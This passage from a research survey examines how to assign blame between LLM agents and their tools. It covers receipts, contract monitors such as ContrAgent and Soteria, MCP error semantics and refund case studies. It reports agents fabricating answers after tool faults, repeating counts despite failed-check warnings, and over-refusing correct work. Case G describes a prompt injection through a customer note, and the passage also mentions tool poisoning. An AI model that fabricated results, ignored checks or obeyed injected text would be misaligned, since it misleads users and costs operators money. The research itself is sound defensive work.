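A signed receipt is a record of a call with a cryptographic signature that reveals later changes. What it proves depends on who signs it. In Basu (2026), *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the program that runs the agent's tools signs each receipt with a key that the model cannot access. A checker can then catch a model that invents a tool call or misquotes a result. On 1,800 synthetic scenarios, Basu's system detected 91% of the planted falsehoods, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean scenarios, and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. The receipt stays valid even if the tool's data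 is wrong.

In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the called service signs the receipt instead and publishes it, encrypted, in a public log. The company running the agent then cannot forge or alter the record. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to a log. In case C, the refund tool would sign a receipt that records its "success" reply. Its vendor couldn't later deny the reply, but the receipt wouldn't show whether the money moved. A receipt from the payment provider would be better evidence. A missing receipt proves little, since the log may return an incomplete set and services don't have to issue receipts. Figuera reported in May 2026 that no services had adopted the scheme.

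The fourth method is to work out the result again. For counts, Dip and colleagues use a rule that any correct search must satisfy:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose a shop has 100 German orders, of which 30 are unpaid, and the agent asks a search tool how many German orders are unpaid. The harness can check the answer by also querying the number of paid German orders and the total number of German orders. The unpaid and paid counts should add up to the total. A correct tool returns 30, 70 and 100, which pass the check. A tool that ignores the payment condition returns 100 for all three queries, so the harness can reject its answer without knowing the right one.

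This takes two extra queries for each condition it tests, but no extra calls to a language model. It misses errors that affect all the queries consistently. For example, a tool might also match "Nigeria" when asked for "Niger", and the three counts would still add up. The rule can also fail for a correct tool if some records have no value for the condition, because they may count as neither B nor "not B".

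Recomputation is better suited to checking tools that answer questions than tools that take actions, because repeating a call can repeat the action. Running the refund tool again to check its result, for example, could pay the customer twice. In a test of multi-step tasks, Dip and colleagues found that sending every call twice repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

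The methods therefore find different faults:

| Evidence | Tool reports "done" but pays nothing | Tool pays correctly but also changes another order | Search tool returns a wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply check | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the count is plausible |
| Reading the order back | Finds it | Misses it | Does not apply |
| Snapshots | Find it | Find it if they cover the other order | Miss it, because nothing changed |
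| Signed receipt from the tool | Preserves the false "done" | Preserves the "done" | Preserves the wrong count |
| Recomputing | Unsafe, because it may pay again | Unsafe | Finds it unless the error is consistent |

### Effects that arrive late

A world check can also run too early. Many online services keep several copies of their data, and an update takes time to reach all of them. If the monitor reads an old copy right after a successful refund, it finds 30 instead of 80 and wrongly blames the tool.

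The contract should therefore include a deadline, such as ten minutes. Until the deadline, the monitor can keep reading the ledger and report "undetermined" while the total is still 30. If the total has not risen by then, the tool is at fault. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) likewise treats a change in the world as confirmed only after separate evidence arrives, such as a callback from the outside system or the user's approval.

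When a tool's reply is lost, the timeout alone does not show that the operation failed, as Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery*. The refund may have gone through before the connection broke. Wang (2026) argues in *Callability Is Not Operability* that better reasoning cannot solve this. If the agent sees the same timeout whether or not the money moved, it does not have the information to decide whether to try again.

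Suppose the agent requests a 40-euro refund on the order, the tool pays it, and the reply is lost. The total refunded is now 70 euros, so another 50 can still be refunded. When the agent sends the request again, the request passes the precondition and the tool pays another 40 euros. Each payment raised the total by exactly the requested amount, so checking each call's contract separately assigns no blame, even though the customer received 80 euros instead of 40.

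An idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with both requests, prevents this by letting the server recognise the second request as a repeat and pay only once. The contract can then require one payment per key. Mansoor and colleagues combined such keys with reading the state before any retry, and tested the combination in a simulator using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite and two office tasks. At the highest fault level, agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 72% and 76% of runs, compared with 20% on both tasks for agents with the added protection.

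### Results that differ between runs

Comparing a tool's result with a recording of an earlier successful run works badly for agents, because they can do the same task in different ways. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared pairs of fault-free runs by the same model on the same task and found that they ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A monitor that treated the first run as the standard would often report a fault where there was none.

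The postcondition "the total is 80" is right only for one order at one moment. A postcondition that relates the state before a call to the state after it, such as "the total rises by the requested amount", avoids this problem because it holds for any starting total.

Changes in live data can still disrupt a check that uses several queries. If a customer pays an invoice between the first and second count, the numbers may not add up even though the tool made no mistake. Changing data can also hide errors. In one of Dip and colleagues' tests, small shifts in the live totals let four wrong answers through. Where possible, the monitor should run all its queries against the same fixed version of the data.

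Some checks are uncertain because a program inferred them from past results. Dip and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate of such a check as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of good results it has held for. When a result fails the check, their harness withholds it only if the estimated rate is 1% or less, which requires at least 98 good results. Otherwise, the harness adds a warning. None of the inferred checks in their experiments reached 98 good results. A failed check of this kind is a reason to investigate a tool, but weak grounds for blaming it.

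### Do agents notice silent faults?

An agent might notice a false result without a monitor, for example because a number contradicts something it read earlier. Kraishan tested how often this happens in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 tasks, including file handling, share trading and travel booking. In each faulty trial, the software around the tools introduced one of four kinds of fault. Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit errors. The fourth kind silently corrupted a result, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

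Another language model then read what the agent wrote after the tool's reply and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem:

| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

Agents reported problems in about a quarter of trials in which the call had succeeded (last row), so some of the 58.8% in the row above may be suspicion unrelated to the corrupted value. The measure could also miss an agent that noticed something but did not write it down.

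Kraishan also told agents to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. This made no difference. Agents noticed silent corruption in 60.6% of trials without the instruction and 59.6% with it. This test covered only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other prompts or models might do better.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) graded the final answers that agents gave users in 2,100 runs with faults. The 30 tasks used real files, databases and a local web server. Depending on the model, agents fabricated in 6 to 26% of these runs, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The fabrication rate was 38.3% when the tool returned only part of the data. That may understate the danger, because this fault left the result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred.

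In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent correctly added the numbers it received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. By contrast, when the operating system denied access to a file, agents said they had no answer in 78.1% of runs.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor with two parts. After an error appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, watched the agent's steps and could suggest corrections. At the end, ordinary code checked whether the main values in the answer appeared in any tool output, and recomputed sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had retrieved. The stronger model also checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once.

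With the monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of faulty runs, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But when tools returned partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor compares the agent's answer with the tools' replies, so it can catch an agent that invents a number but not a tool that leaves out half the rows. A monitor would need to count the rows in the database to blame the tool.

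Neither of these studies tested any of the strongest models of late 2026. Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and one that does not. Kaynar and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Newer models can also miss silent faults. Dip and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna) on questions about how many records in a catalogue matched certain conditions. When the catalogue silently miscounted, the three gave wrong answers in 59.0 to 89.4% of runs, and Sol did worst. The catalogue returned only a number, so the models had little reason to suspect an error. *AgentFaultBench* (2026), which compares agents' claims with the actual state, flagged no silent failures by the Claude and GPT models it tested. The gap between these results suggests that detection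 depends heavily on the type of fault and the available evidence, so no single rate describes how well agents notice silent faults.

In another experiment, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results without a usable value. When the result carried an error status, the model never gave a dishonest answer under their standard prompt. When the status was "ok", it gave one in up to 45.3% of cases, depending on what was wrong with the value. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate of dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Many of the tool results were visibly defective, with a value such as "[REDACTED]", but in case C the model sees only "done", so it would have no visible defect to notice when following the same instruction.

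### Must the agent verify the result?

Suppose in case C the agent believes the tool's "done" reply and tells the customer that 50 euros are on the way. The statement is false, but the agent has not broken its contract with the tool. Its request met the precondition, so under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule it was entitled to rely on the reply. The tool alone is at fault, even if the agent could easily have checked the ledger.

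The shop can create a duty to verify by adding a second contract, between itself and the agent. This contract could require the agent to read the ledger after each refund and confirm that the total has risen by the right amount before telling the customer that the refund is complete. A trace contract can enforce this because it covers the order of the calls. The agent then breaks the contract if it skips the reading, even if the refund went through, or if it reads 30 and announces the refund anyway. Agents do sometimes ignore such evidence. When Dip and colleagues' harness warned seven open models that a count had failed a check, the models still reported that count in 64.4% of those runs.

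A duty to verify is reasonable only if the agent has access to the ledger. Having the harness read the ledger also works better than leaving it to the model. When Dip and colleagues told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the check on counts themselves, wrong answers under faults fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer. When the harness ran the check and withheld bad counts, at most 1.4% of each model's answers under faults were wrong, and 98.1% of answers on fault-free tasks were correct. Because the harness is part of the agent, the agent fulfils its duty when the harness reads the ledger. If the agent passes the false "done" to a second agent, the second agent's own contract determines whether it must check again.

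## What do current agent systems check, and do they name a party at fault?

Most agent systems check something when an agent calls a tool, but few decide who is at fault. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the format of requests and replies, and research systems add rules about what an agent may do.

### What MCP requires

In MCP's specification, "must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason. The July 2026 rules from Model Context Protocol divide the work as follows:

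| Part of the contract | Server | Client (the agent's side) |
|---|---|---|
| Input schema | Must publish one and validate all inputs | Should show the inputs to the user before the call |
| Output schema | May publish one, and must then return structured results that match it | Should validate results against it |
| Behaviour hints | May publish them | Must treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted |
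| Errors | Reports them in one of two forms | Should pass tool execution errors to the model, and may pass on protocol errors |

A tool's input schema is a simple precondition, and its output schema is a simple postcondition. A tool without an output schema has no postcondition on the form of its results.

The server validates the inputs, so an "invalid argument" error is the server's own assessment of the caller's request. The harness also has access to the schema and can check the same request against it. If the request matches the schema and the server still rejects it as malformed, the server is at fault, as with the refund tool whose code read `amount_cents` instead of `amount`.

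An accepted Model Context Protocol proposal lets a tool's input and output schemas use the 2020-12 version of JSON Schema, a standard for describing data. The schemas can now include rules that combine several conditions, so a refund tool could require either an order number or an invoice number. However, a schema still tests one message at a time, so an output schema cannot require the reply to contain the same amount as the request.

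Some conditions appear only in a tool's description. For example, the specification recommends that if a server keeps a shopping basket between calls, its description should state how long the basket lasts, such as 24 hours without activity. An agent that uses the basket after two idle days has then violated that limit. If the description gives no limit, the server is at fault under Meyer's No Hidden Clauses rule. A monitor can enforce the written limit only if somebody turns it into a condition that code can test.

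### Can an agent trust a tool's hints?

Hints describe what a tool does, which schemas cannot. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists four, each with a default that applies if the server leaves it out:

| Hint | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
| Destructive | The tool may delete or overwrite data | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
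| Open world | The tool deals with outside systems | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a missing hint does little harm. A false hint is more dangerous because it can make a tool look safer than it is. Suppose a refund tool's own hint marks it as read-only, so the harness skips the user's confirmation and the tool pays out money. Under an ordinary contract, the tool would be at fault because it did not behave as declared.

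However, the MCP reference page *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that hints may not describe a tool faithfully, and that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. If the server in the example was untrusted, the harness should not have skipped the confirmation. If the agent's operator had good reason to trust the server, it makes sense to treat the hint as a postcondition, which a monitor can test by comparing snapshots of the ledger.

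### What MCP's error types reveal about fault

A protocol error concerns the structure of a request or a failure of the server. A tool execution error appears inside an ordinary result, with the field `isError` set to true. Each type can result from a mistake on either side:

| Problem | Form of the error | Likely party at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Request does not fit the protocol's format | Protocol error | Agent |
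| Server fails internally | Protocol error | Tool server |
| Amount is out of range | Tool execution error | Agent |
| Outside service that the tool uses fails | Tool execution error | Tool, if it promised a result |

The division between tool execution errors and protocol errors serves to help models correct their requests rather than to assign blame. According to Model Context Protocol, tool execution errors contain information that a model can use to make the correction, such as "the date must be in the future", while models are less likely to be able to fix protocol errors. A program that counted every tool execution error against the tool would blame it for rejecting amounts that the agent should not have requested.

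The agent may also have relied on an outdated list of tools. Servers now state how long a client may keep its copy of the list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. If a vendor removes a tool within that time and the agent calls it, the server returns "unknown tool". The error is weak evidence that the agent is at fault, because the agent was allowed to use that list.

### Contracts that cover only the agent

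Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts Meyer's design by contract to whole agent sessions. A contract in this system, ABC for short, has four parts:

C = (P, I, G, R)

P stands for preconditions, I for invariants that must hold throughout the session, G for governance rules on the agent's actions, and R for recovery steps. Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. The agent may briefly break a soft one if it recovers.

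ABC checks the contract at each action, but its standard of compliance is statistical. The contract must hold with probability at least p, deviations must stay within a tolerance δ, and the agent must recover within k steps. If p is 0.95, an agent can meet the standard even if one session in twenty breaks the contract. The monitor can therefore report a single improper refund as a violation, but that doesn't show that the agent fails the standard.

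Bhardwaj tested the system in 1,980 sessions with seven models. It detected between 5.2 and 6.8 soft violations per session. Agents without contracts missed all of these because nothing was checking for them. Compliance with hard rules was 88 to 100%. The rate of successful recovery ranged from 17% to 100%, depending on the model. Checking took less than 10 milliseconds per action.

ABC can therefore show which expectation an agent failed to meet. It does not determine whether the agent or a tool was at fault, because the contract sets expectations for the agent but not for the tools.

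### Failed assumptions and failed guarantees

ContrAgent, the system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, comes closer to assigning blame. Its assumptions about the environment (A) and guarantees by the agent (G) are temporal logic formulas, which can express conditions such as "always" and "eventually" over a sequence of tool calls.

For the shop, a contract could look like this:

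```
A = always (ledger lookup → result is a number)
G = always (refund → amount ≤ 90)
```

While the agent runs, the monitor gives the contract one of three values:

```
IDLE     if A has failed permanently
FAIL     if G has failed permanently and A has not
ACTIVE   otherwise
```

A failure is permanent if no later event could repair it. A refund request for 100 euros permanently breaks the rule "always at most 90". By contrast, the rule "after a refund, eventually send a confirmation" stays open until the session ends, because the agent could still send one.

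The formula separates these four runs:

| Ledger lookup returns | Agent requests | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | ACTIVE |
| 90 | 100 | FAIL |
| An error message instead of a number | 60 | IDLE |
| An error message instead of a number | 100 | IDLE |

At the end of a session, the agent is at fault if A held and G did not. This is the same rule as for single calls, but with the agent as the supplier. The lookup is responsible for giving the agent a usable number, and the agent is responsible to the shop for keeping the refund within the limit.

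A recorded trace can produce a misleading verdict. Suppose the lookup returns 90 at ten o'clock and the agent then requests a refund of 100. At eleven, a second lookup returns an error message. The full trace now breaks the assumption, so the final value is IDLE, even though the lookup had worked when the agent exceeded the limit. An investigator can avoid this by evaluating the trace only up to the refund. In live use, ContrAgent would have caught the request at ten.

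When a call breaks a contract, ContrAgent can block it, replace it with a safer call or refer it to a person. The model receives an explanation, for example that it must check the policy before issuing a refund. ContrAgent can also withhold a tool result that breaks an assumption, but this does not undo what the tool has already done.

Its developers tested it on 280 customer-service tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some tasks were permitted under the company's written procedure and others were forbidden:

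| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt alone blocked 45% of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still blocked 98% because its verdict does not depend on the agent's model.

Contracts catch only the violations their rules cover. When the developers applied the same contracts to 5,435 recorded unsafe runs, the contracts detected about 75%. Correcting the most influential input to the checks raised detection by only 0.3 percentage points, so most of the misses came from rules the contracts lacked. In another test, the developers left out any rule that needed facts from the company's database. The shop's 90-euro limit is such a rule, unless the agent looks up the figure and the monitor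 can read the result.

ContrAgent's report identifies the contract, the action and whether the assumption or the guarantee failed. A failed guarantee points to the agent, but a failed assumption points only to the environment, which includes the user's input, permissions and other agents as well as tools.

### When a tool result breaks the contract

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses separate contracts for tools and for company policy. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. Policies are formulas about the whole trace. One airline rule requires the refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, so the agent cannot make up a figure.

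Soteria checks these conditions twice. Before the agent calls any tool, a model writes a plan, and a verification program called Dafny tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the contracts and policies and cannot get stuck. In one example, a plan for cancelling a flight booking checks when the customer booked but not whether the customer has already flown. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it. A monitor then checks each call as the agent makes it, because the agent may depart from the plan.

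If a call breaks a precondition or a policy, the monitor blocks it, and the plan shows the agent what else it could do. If a tool's result breaks the postcondition, Soteria stops the whole run. The stated reason is that the "tool contracts are unsound", so Soteria treats the contract as wrong and does not blame the tool.

This makes sense for planning, because the proof assumed that the tool would meet its postcondition and no longer applies once the tool fails to do so, whatever the reason. But assigning blame depends on the reason. If a payment tool returns no confirmation number, the tool may have a bug, or the contract's author may have expected a number that the vendor never offered. The ordinary rule would blame the tool in both cases, which is wrong when the contract's author made the mistake, while Soteria's explanation is wrong when the tool has a bug.

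The researchers tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models, and no run broke a contract or policy. No other system avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks. ABC, one of those systems, avoided them on 52% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. Soteria's perfect score is less surprising given that its monitor blocks calls using the same rules the researchers used to count violations. They also corrected and added rules while auditing the results.

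The gain in completed tasks is stronger evidence that the plans help. On average, Soteria completed 1.7 times as many tasks without a violation as the best alternative. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% of the airline tasks, compared with 56%. It cost about 80 cents per airline task, compared with 32 cents for the same model without safeguards. It completed at most 18.6% of the longer tasks involving files and documents with any model.

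One rule in those longer tasks required the agent to read a file back after writing it, similar to a duty to check the ledger after a refund. A monitor that only approves or blocks individual calls cannot make the agent take a later action. Soteria can confirm in advance that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and it checks for unmet duties when the task ends.

### When the agent must prove that a call is safe

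Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, require the agent to attach a mathematical proof to every tool call. The contract sets out conditions that must hold at every moment. Each tool comes with a model, here meaning a formal description of every state the system could enter during a call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove:

The contract's conditions hold for every state that fits what the agent can see and every state that the tool's model allows during the call.

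In the shop, the condition would be that total refunds never exceed the 120 euros collected. The shop has already refunded 30 euros on the order. If the agent requests another 50, the tool's model allows the total to be anywhere from 30 to 80 euros during the call, so the agent can prove that the call is safe. If it requests 100, the total could reach 130, and no valid proof exists. The Airlock rejects the call, returns the reason and runs nothing.

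In the developers' example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows only hotels rated 7 or higher, and lets the agent send a passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel's rating is missing, and the rating then comes back as 5, below the minimum. Because the agent cannot prove that the booking meets the contract, the Airlock can reject it without detecting the conflict of interest.

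The main result is a theorem, which the researchers also formalised in the proof language Lean. It guarantees that the contract's conditions hold from start to finish for any agent, even a malicious one, under four assumptions:

- The program that checks proofs accepts only valid ones.
- Each tool's model covers everything the tool can really do.
- The Airlock's own control step starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it there between calls.
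- The Airlock runs as designed.

The theorem also implies that if a condition fails after the contract starts, at least one of the four assumptions is false. Suppose the agent proves that a refund of 50 euros is safe, but the tool pays it twice. The total reaches 130 euros, which the tool's model did not allow, so the second assumption is false. The agent is cleared, and the next step is to find out who vouched for the model. Ciliberto and colleagues want someone to be responsible for each assumption, which would tell an investigator whom to ask first.

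The guarantee concerns the state as the tools would report it. The researchers treat the accuracy of those reports as a separate question, which arises when a tool falsely reports "done". The Airlock's log also records accepted requests but not rejected ones, so it has the same gap as the violation log of the tolerant refund tool.

### How the four systems would treat the same mistakes

The differences are easiest to see in case A, the request for 100 euros, and case B, the double payment. The table assumes that somebody has written suitable rules for each system and that it can read the ledger:

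| System | Case A: improper request | Case B: double payment |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | Reports that the agent broke a rule | Has no duty of the tool to test |
| ContrAgent | Blocks the call and reports a failed guarantee | Reports a failed assumption about the environment |
| Soteria | Blocks the call and reports the broken condition | Stops the run and treats the tool's contract as wrong |
| Proof-carrying contracts | Rejects the call for lack of a valid proof | Shows that the tool's model, or another assumption, is wrong |

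All four can deal with the improper request. None of them reports that the refund tool is at fault for the double payment, although ContrAgent could come close if its environment contained only that tool. Their developers mainly wanted to prevent harmful actions by agents, which doesn't require deciding who is responsible when a tool fails.

### What programs check when they call a model

The agent, treated so far as a single party, contains a harness and a language model. Before calling a tool, the harness calls the model, whose output determines what to request. In that call, the harness is the client and the model is the supplier.

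In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the relationship between program and model in 40 popular open-source agent systems. They found 496 call sites, where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. They divided the contract at each site into conditions before the call, conditions in the request (such as prompt instructions), and conditions on the reply.

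A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so the researchers needed a standard independent of the code. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve without mentioning how the code did it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used that description to work out the conditions the call needed. A third extracted the conditions the code enforced, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, in full or in samples, and made 17,428 judgements.

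Programs had checks both before and after the call at 82% of sites. However, 63% of the expected conditions were not fully met, and only 5.3% of sites met their whole contract. At the median site, the program met a third of it. The shortfall was largest for replies:

| Part of the contract | Expected conditions not fully met |
|---|---|
| Before the call | 62% |
| In the request | 47% |
| On the reply | 72% |

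The figures of 82% and 5.3% are compatible because many checks test too little. STORM, a program that writes research articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and tells it to answer "Yes." or "No." followed by a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No". It therefore counts some replies that break the instruction as approval, such as "no" in lower case or a reply that begins with an explanation.

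Most of these gaps are not dangerous. Weng and colleagues excluded 83% of them from their security tests, for reasons such as that they arose before the model replied, that another check stopped the bad value, or that they could only lower the result's quality. Enforcing the missing condition would block or narrow a path to harm for 114 of the 1,697 gaps (about 7%).

The researchers grouped these 114 gaps into 60 weaknesses, tested them in isolated copies of the systems, and were able to trigger 38. Changing the code to enforce the missing condition stopped the original problem in all 38 and removed the weakness completely in 23. When a test failed to trigger a weakness, it was usually because the model or its provider's safety filter refused to produce the harmful value. Those weaknesses could become active if the developer switched to another model, even if the code stayed the same.

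The 63% depends on which conditions the first two AI agents judged necessary for each call. The reviewers agreed closely on those conditions, but they also co-wrote the study, and a system's developers might consider some of the conditions unnecessary. Even so, the study is good evidence that the number of checks is a poor guide to whether they are sufficient.

### Was it the model or the harness?

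When the monitor between agent and tool blames the agent, a second contract inside the agent can divide that verdict. For the refund, the harness's duty is to give the model the correct limit and to send on what the model proposes. The model's duty is to propose an amount within the limit it was given:

| Inside the agent | Sent to the tool | Verdict between agent and tool | Verdict inside the agent |
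|---|---|---|---|
| Harness supplies the limit of 90, model proposes 100 | 100 | Agent | Model |
| Harness supplies an outdated limit of 120, model proposes 100 | 100 | Agent | Harness |
| Harness supplies the limit of 90, model proposes 60, harness misreads it as 600 | 600 | Agent | Harness |
| Harness supplies the limit of 90, model proposes 100, harness holds it back | Nothing | No one | Model |

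The first three rows look alike from the tool's side. In the last row, the model made the same mistake as in the first row, but the agent as a whole kept its contract with the tool.

The first row leaves open whether the harness should have caught the mistake. Meyer advises against duplicate checks on the assumption that a programmer has written the supplier's code to guarantee the result. A model comes with no such guarantee, and Weng and colleagues argue that a condition on its reply holds only where the program checks it. The developer should therefore explicitly require the harness to test every amount before sending it.

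How a program enforces a condition also suggests where to look when the condition fails. Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| Enforcement | Refund example | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt asks the model to comply | "Never refund more than 90 euros" | The model made a mistake, or text it read misled it |
| Code checks the reply | Harness compares the amount with 90 | The check has a bug |
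| The model lacks the ability | Harness never offers the refund tool | The restriction was not really in place |

Programs relied on the prompt alone to enforce 67% of the conditions they placed in the request. These included 268 simple rules about form, such as a maximum list length, that code could have tested. If an agent breaks such a rule, it is correct to say that the model ignored its instructions, but the developer could have prevented the violation with a few lines of code.

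MCP's errors give only weak evidence of who is at fault. A badly formed request often points to the harness, which builds the message, while an amount out of range often points to the model. But an "unknown tool" error could mean that the model invented a name or that the harness offered a tool that no longer existed. Telling these apart requires the list of tools the model received and the model's original reply, which only the agent's side has.

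Under the inner contract, the model is also not at fault in case C, where the tool reports "done" without paying. If the harness passes the reply on unchanged and the model repeats it to the customer, the model has reported the result it received.

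## Can both sides be at fault, or neither?

A single check of the refund contract assigns blame to the agent, the tool or no one. But most incidents involve several calls, and some involve several contracts, so two parties can be at fault, or the shop can lose money without anyone breaking a contract. The four cases below start from the same order as before, with 30 of its 120 euros refunded and 90 left.

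### Another tool gives the wrong figure

In Case D, the agent asks a balance tool how much the shop can still refund. The tool reports 100 euros, and the agent requests a refund of that amount.

Under the refund contract, the agent is to blame, because the precondition limits the amount no matter how the agent arrived at it. If the balance tool has a contract too, its postcondition requires the reported figure to equal captured − refunded, which is 90. A monitor that covers both tools therefore blames the balance tool first and, if it keeps running, the agent one call later.

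Both verdicts are correct because they concern different agreements. The balance tool had to give the agent a correct figure, and the agent had to give the refund tool a proper amount. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes kinds of failure between companies. A poor proposal, an unauthorized acceptance and a failed execution arise at different boundaries and need different remedies.

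If the shop runs both tools, blaming the agent makes little sense, because the balance tool may be the agent's only way to check the limit. The shop could change the precondition so that the amount must not exceed the last reported balance. The agent would then not be at fault, but the refund tool would have to pay the 100 euros or break its own contract. Or the shop could make a correct balance an assumption of the agent's contract, using the format in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*. The monitor would then report a failed assumption instead of blaming the agent.

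### The agent repeats a request after a timeout

**Case E.** The agent requests 50 euros. The tool pays, which brings the refunded total to 80, but the reply never arrives. The agent sends the request again. Only 40 euros can still be refunded, so the second request breaks the precondition. The monitor only logs violations, so the tool pays again and the total reaches 130.

The refund contract blames the agent, even though a lost reply looks the same to the agent as a payment that never happened. The contract author can decide in advance who bears this risk by adding a clause:

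| Clause | Verdict in case E |
|---|---|
| None | Agent, because 50 is more than 40 |
| After a timeout, the agent must read the ledger before repeating a request | Agent, because it skipped the reading |
| A repeat with the same idempotency key is always proper, and the tool must pay only once per key | Tool, because it paid twice |
| The tool must deliver a reply within 30 seconds | Tool for the first call, agent for the second |

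The third row assumes that the agent sent the same key both times. If it attached a new key to the second request, the tool could not recognise the repeat, so the agent is at fault. This clause is usually the best choice, because the tool has a record of its own payments and the agent may not.

In the last row, both parties are at fault. The tool is at fault even if the network lost the reply, because the clause makes it responsible for delivery. If the clause required the tool only to send a reply, a monitor on the agent's side would have to report "undetermined" for the first call.

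### The balance changes after the check

**Case F.** The agent requests 50 euros, and the monitor confirms that 50 ≤ 90. Before the tool runs, a colleague refunds 60 euros on the same order through another system. Only 30 euros are left, but the tool pays 50. Refunds now total 140 euros, 20 more than the shop collected.

Neither side broke its duty. The amount was in range when the monitor checked it, and the tool paid exactly that amount. The colleague's refund was in range too. This is a race condition, of the kind security researchers call a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw.

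The monitor's verdict depends on when it read the old total, which it needs for the postcondition:

| Colleague's refund arrives | Old total | Expected total | Ledger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor reads the old total | 90 | 140 | 140 | No one |
| After the monitor reads the old total | 30 | 80 | 140 | Tool, wrongly |

If the tool notices that only 30 euros are left and refuses to pay, the monitor blames it in both rows.

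Strictly, a precondition has to hold when the tool starts, and by then 50 was too much. On that reading the agent is at fault, like the agent that scheduled a refund for midnight. But the agent in the refund case could have scheduled a fresh lookup, whereas this agent had just passed the check. The contract should therefore state when the precondition has to hold.

A better design removes the gap by having the tool lock the order, check the limit and pay before anyone else can change the ledger. The tool is then responsible for the limit, as under the tolerant contract, and is at fault if its payment takes the total above 120 euros.

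Agents give such races more time to occur, because the model may reason for a while between looking something up and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes a defence that first uses GPT-4o to identify pairs of tools that could form a check followed by a use, such as a balance lookup and a refund. It then replaces such a pair with one fused tool while the agent runs.

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that this defence, combined with rewritten prompts, cut the rate of these flaws from 12% to 8% on 66 test tasks. It also describes the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action. Fusing two tools removes the model's processing time between them, but the colleague's refund could still arrive while the fused tool is running unless that tool locks the order.

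### A valid reply misleads the agent

**Case G.** A customer writes in an order's note field that shop policy entitles them to a full refund. The agent calls a tool that returns the note in a reply that fits the tool's schema. The agent treats the text as an instruction and refunds 90 euros that the shop did not owe.

No contract has failed. The first tool returned the note as stored, the refund was within the limit, and the refund tool paid the right amount. The customer wrote the misleading text but is not a party to either contract.

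The shop can add a clause to its own contract with the agent, such as one requiring the agent to find an approved return in the shop's records before it issues a refund. Code can test this from the trace, and in case G the test would blame the agent.

A clause on the tool is harder to enforce. It might forbid text that instructs the agent, but a monitor would have to judge what the text means. One defence in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* scans for known patterns, then applies a trained classifier, and finally uses a language model to decide. Each step can misclassify text. The clause would also be unreasonable for a tool whose purpose is to return whatever customers wrote.

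It is more reasonable to hold a vendor responsible for misleading text in its tool's description. In one study covered by the review, 5.5% of 1,899 open-source MCP servers had this problem, known as tool poisoning.

### When both parties must act

Meyer's contracts make one party responsible for each condition. Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame*, study contracts for actions that need two parties, such as two robots lifting a package together. They use deontic logic, the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions. In each step, both parties choose which actions to attempt, and an action succeeds only if both attempt it:

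| Rule | How it can be broken | Who gets the blame |
|---|---|---|
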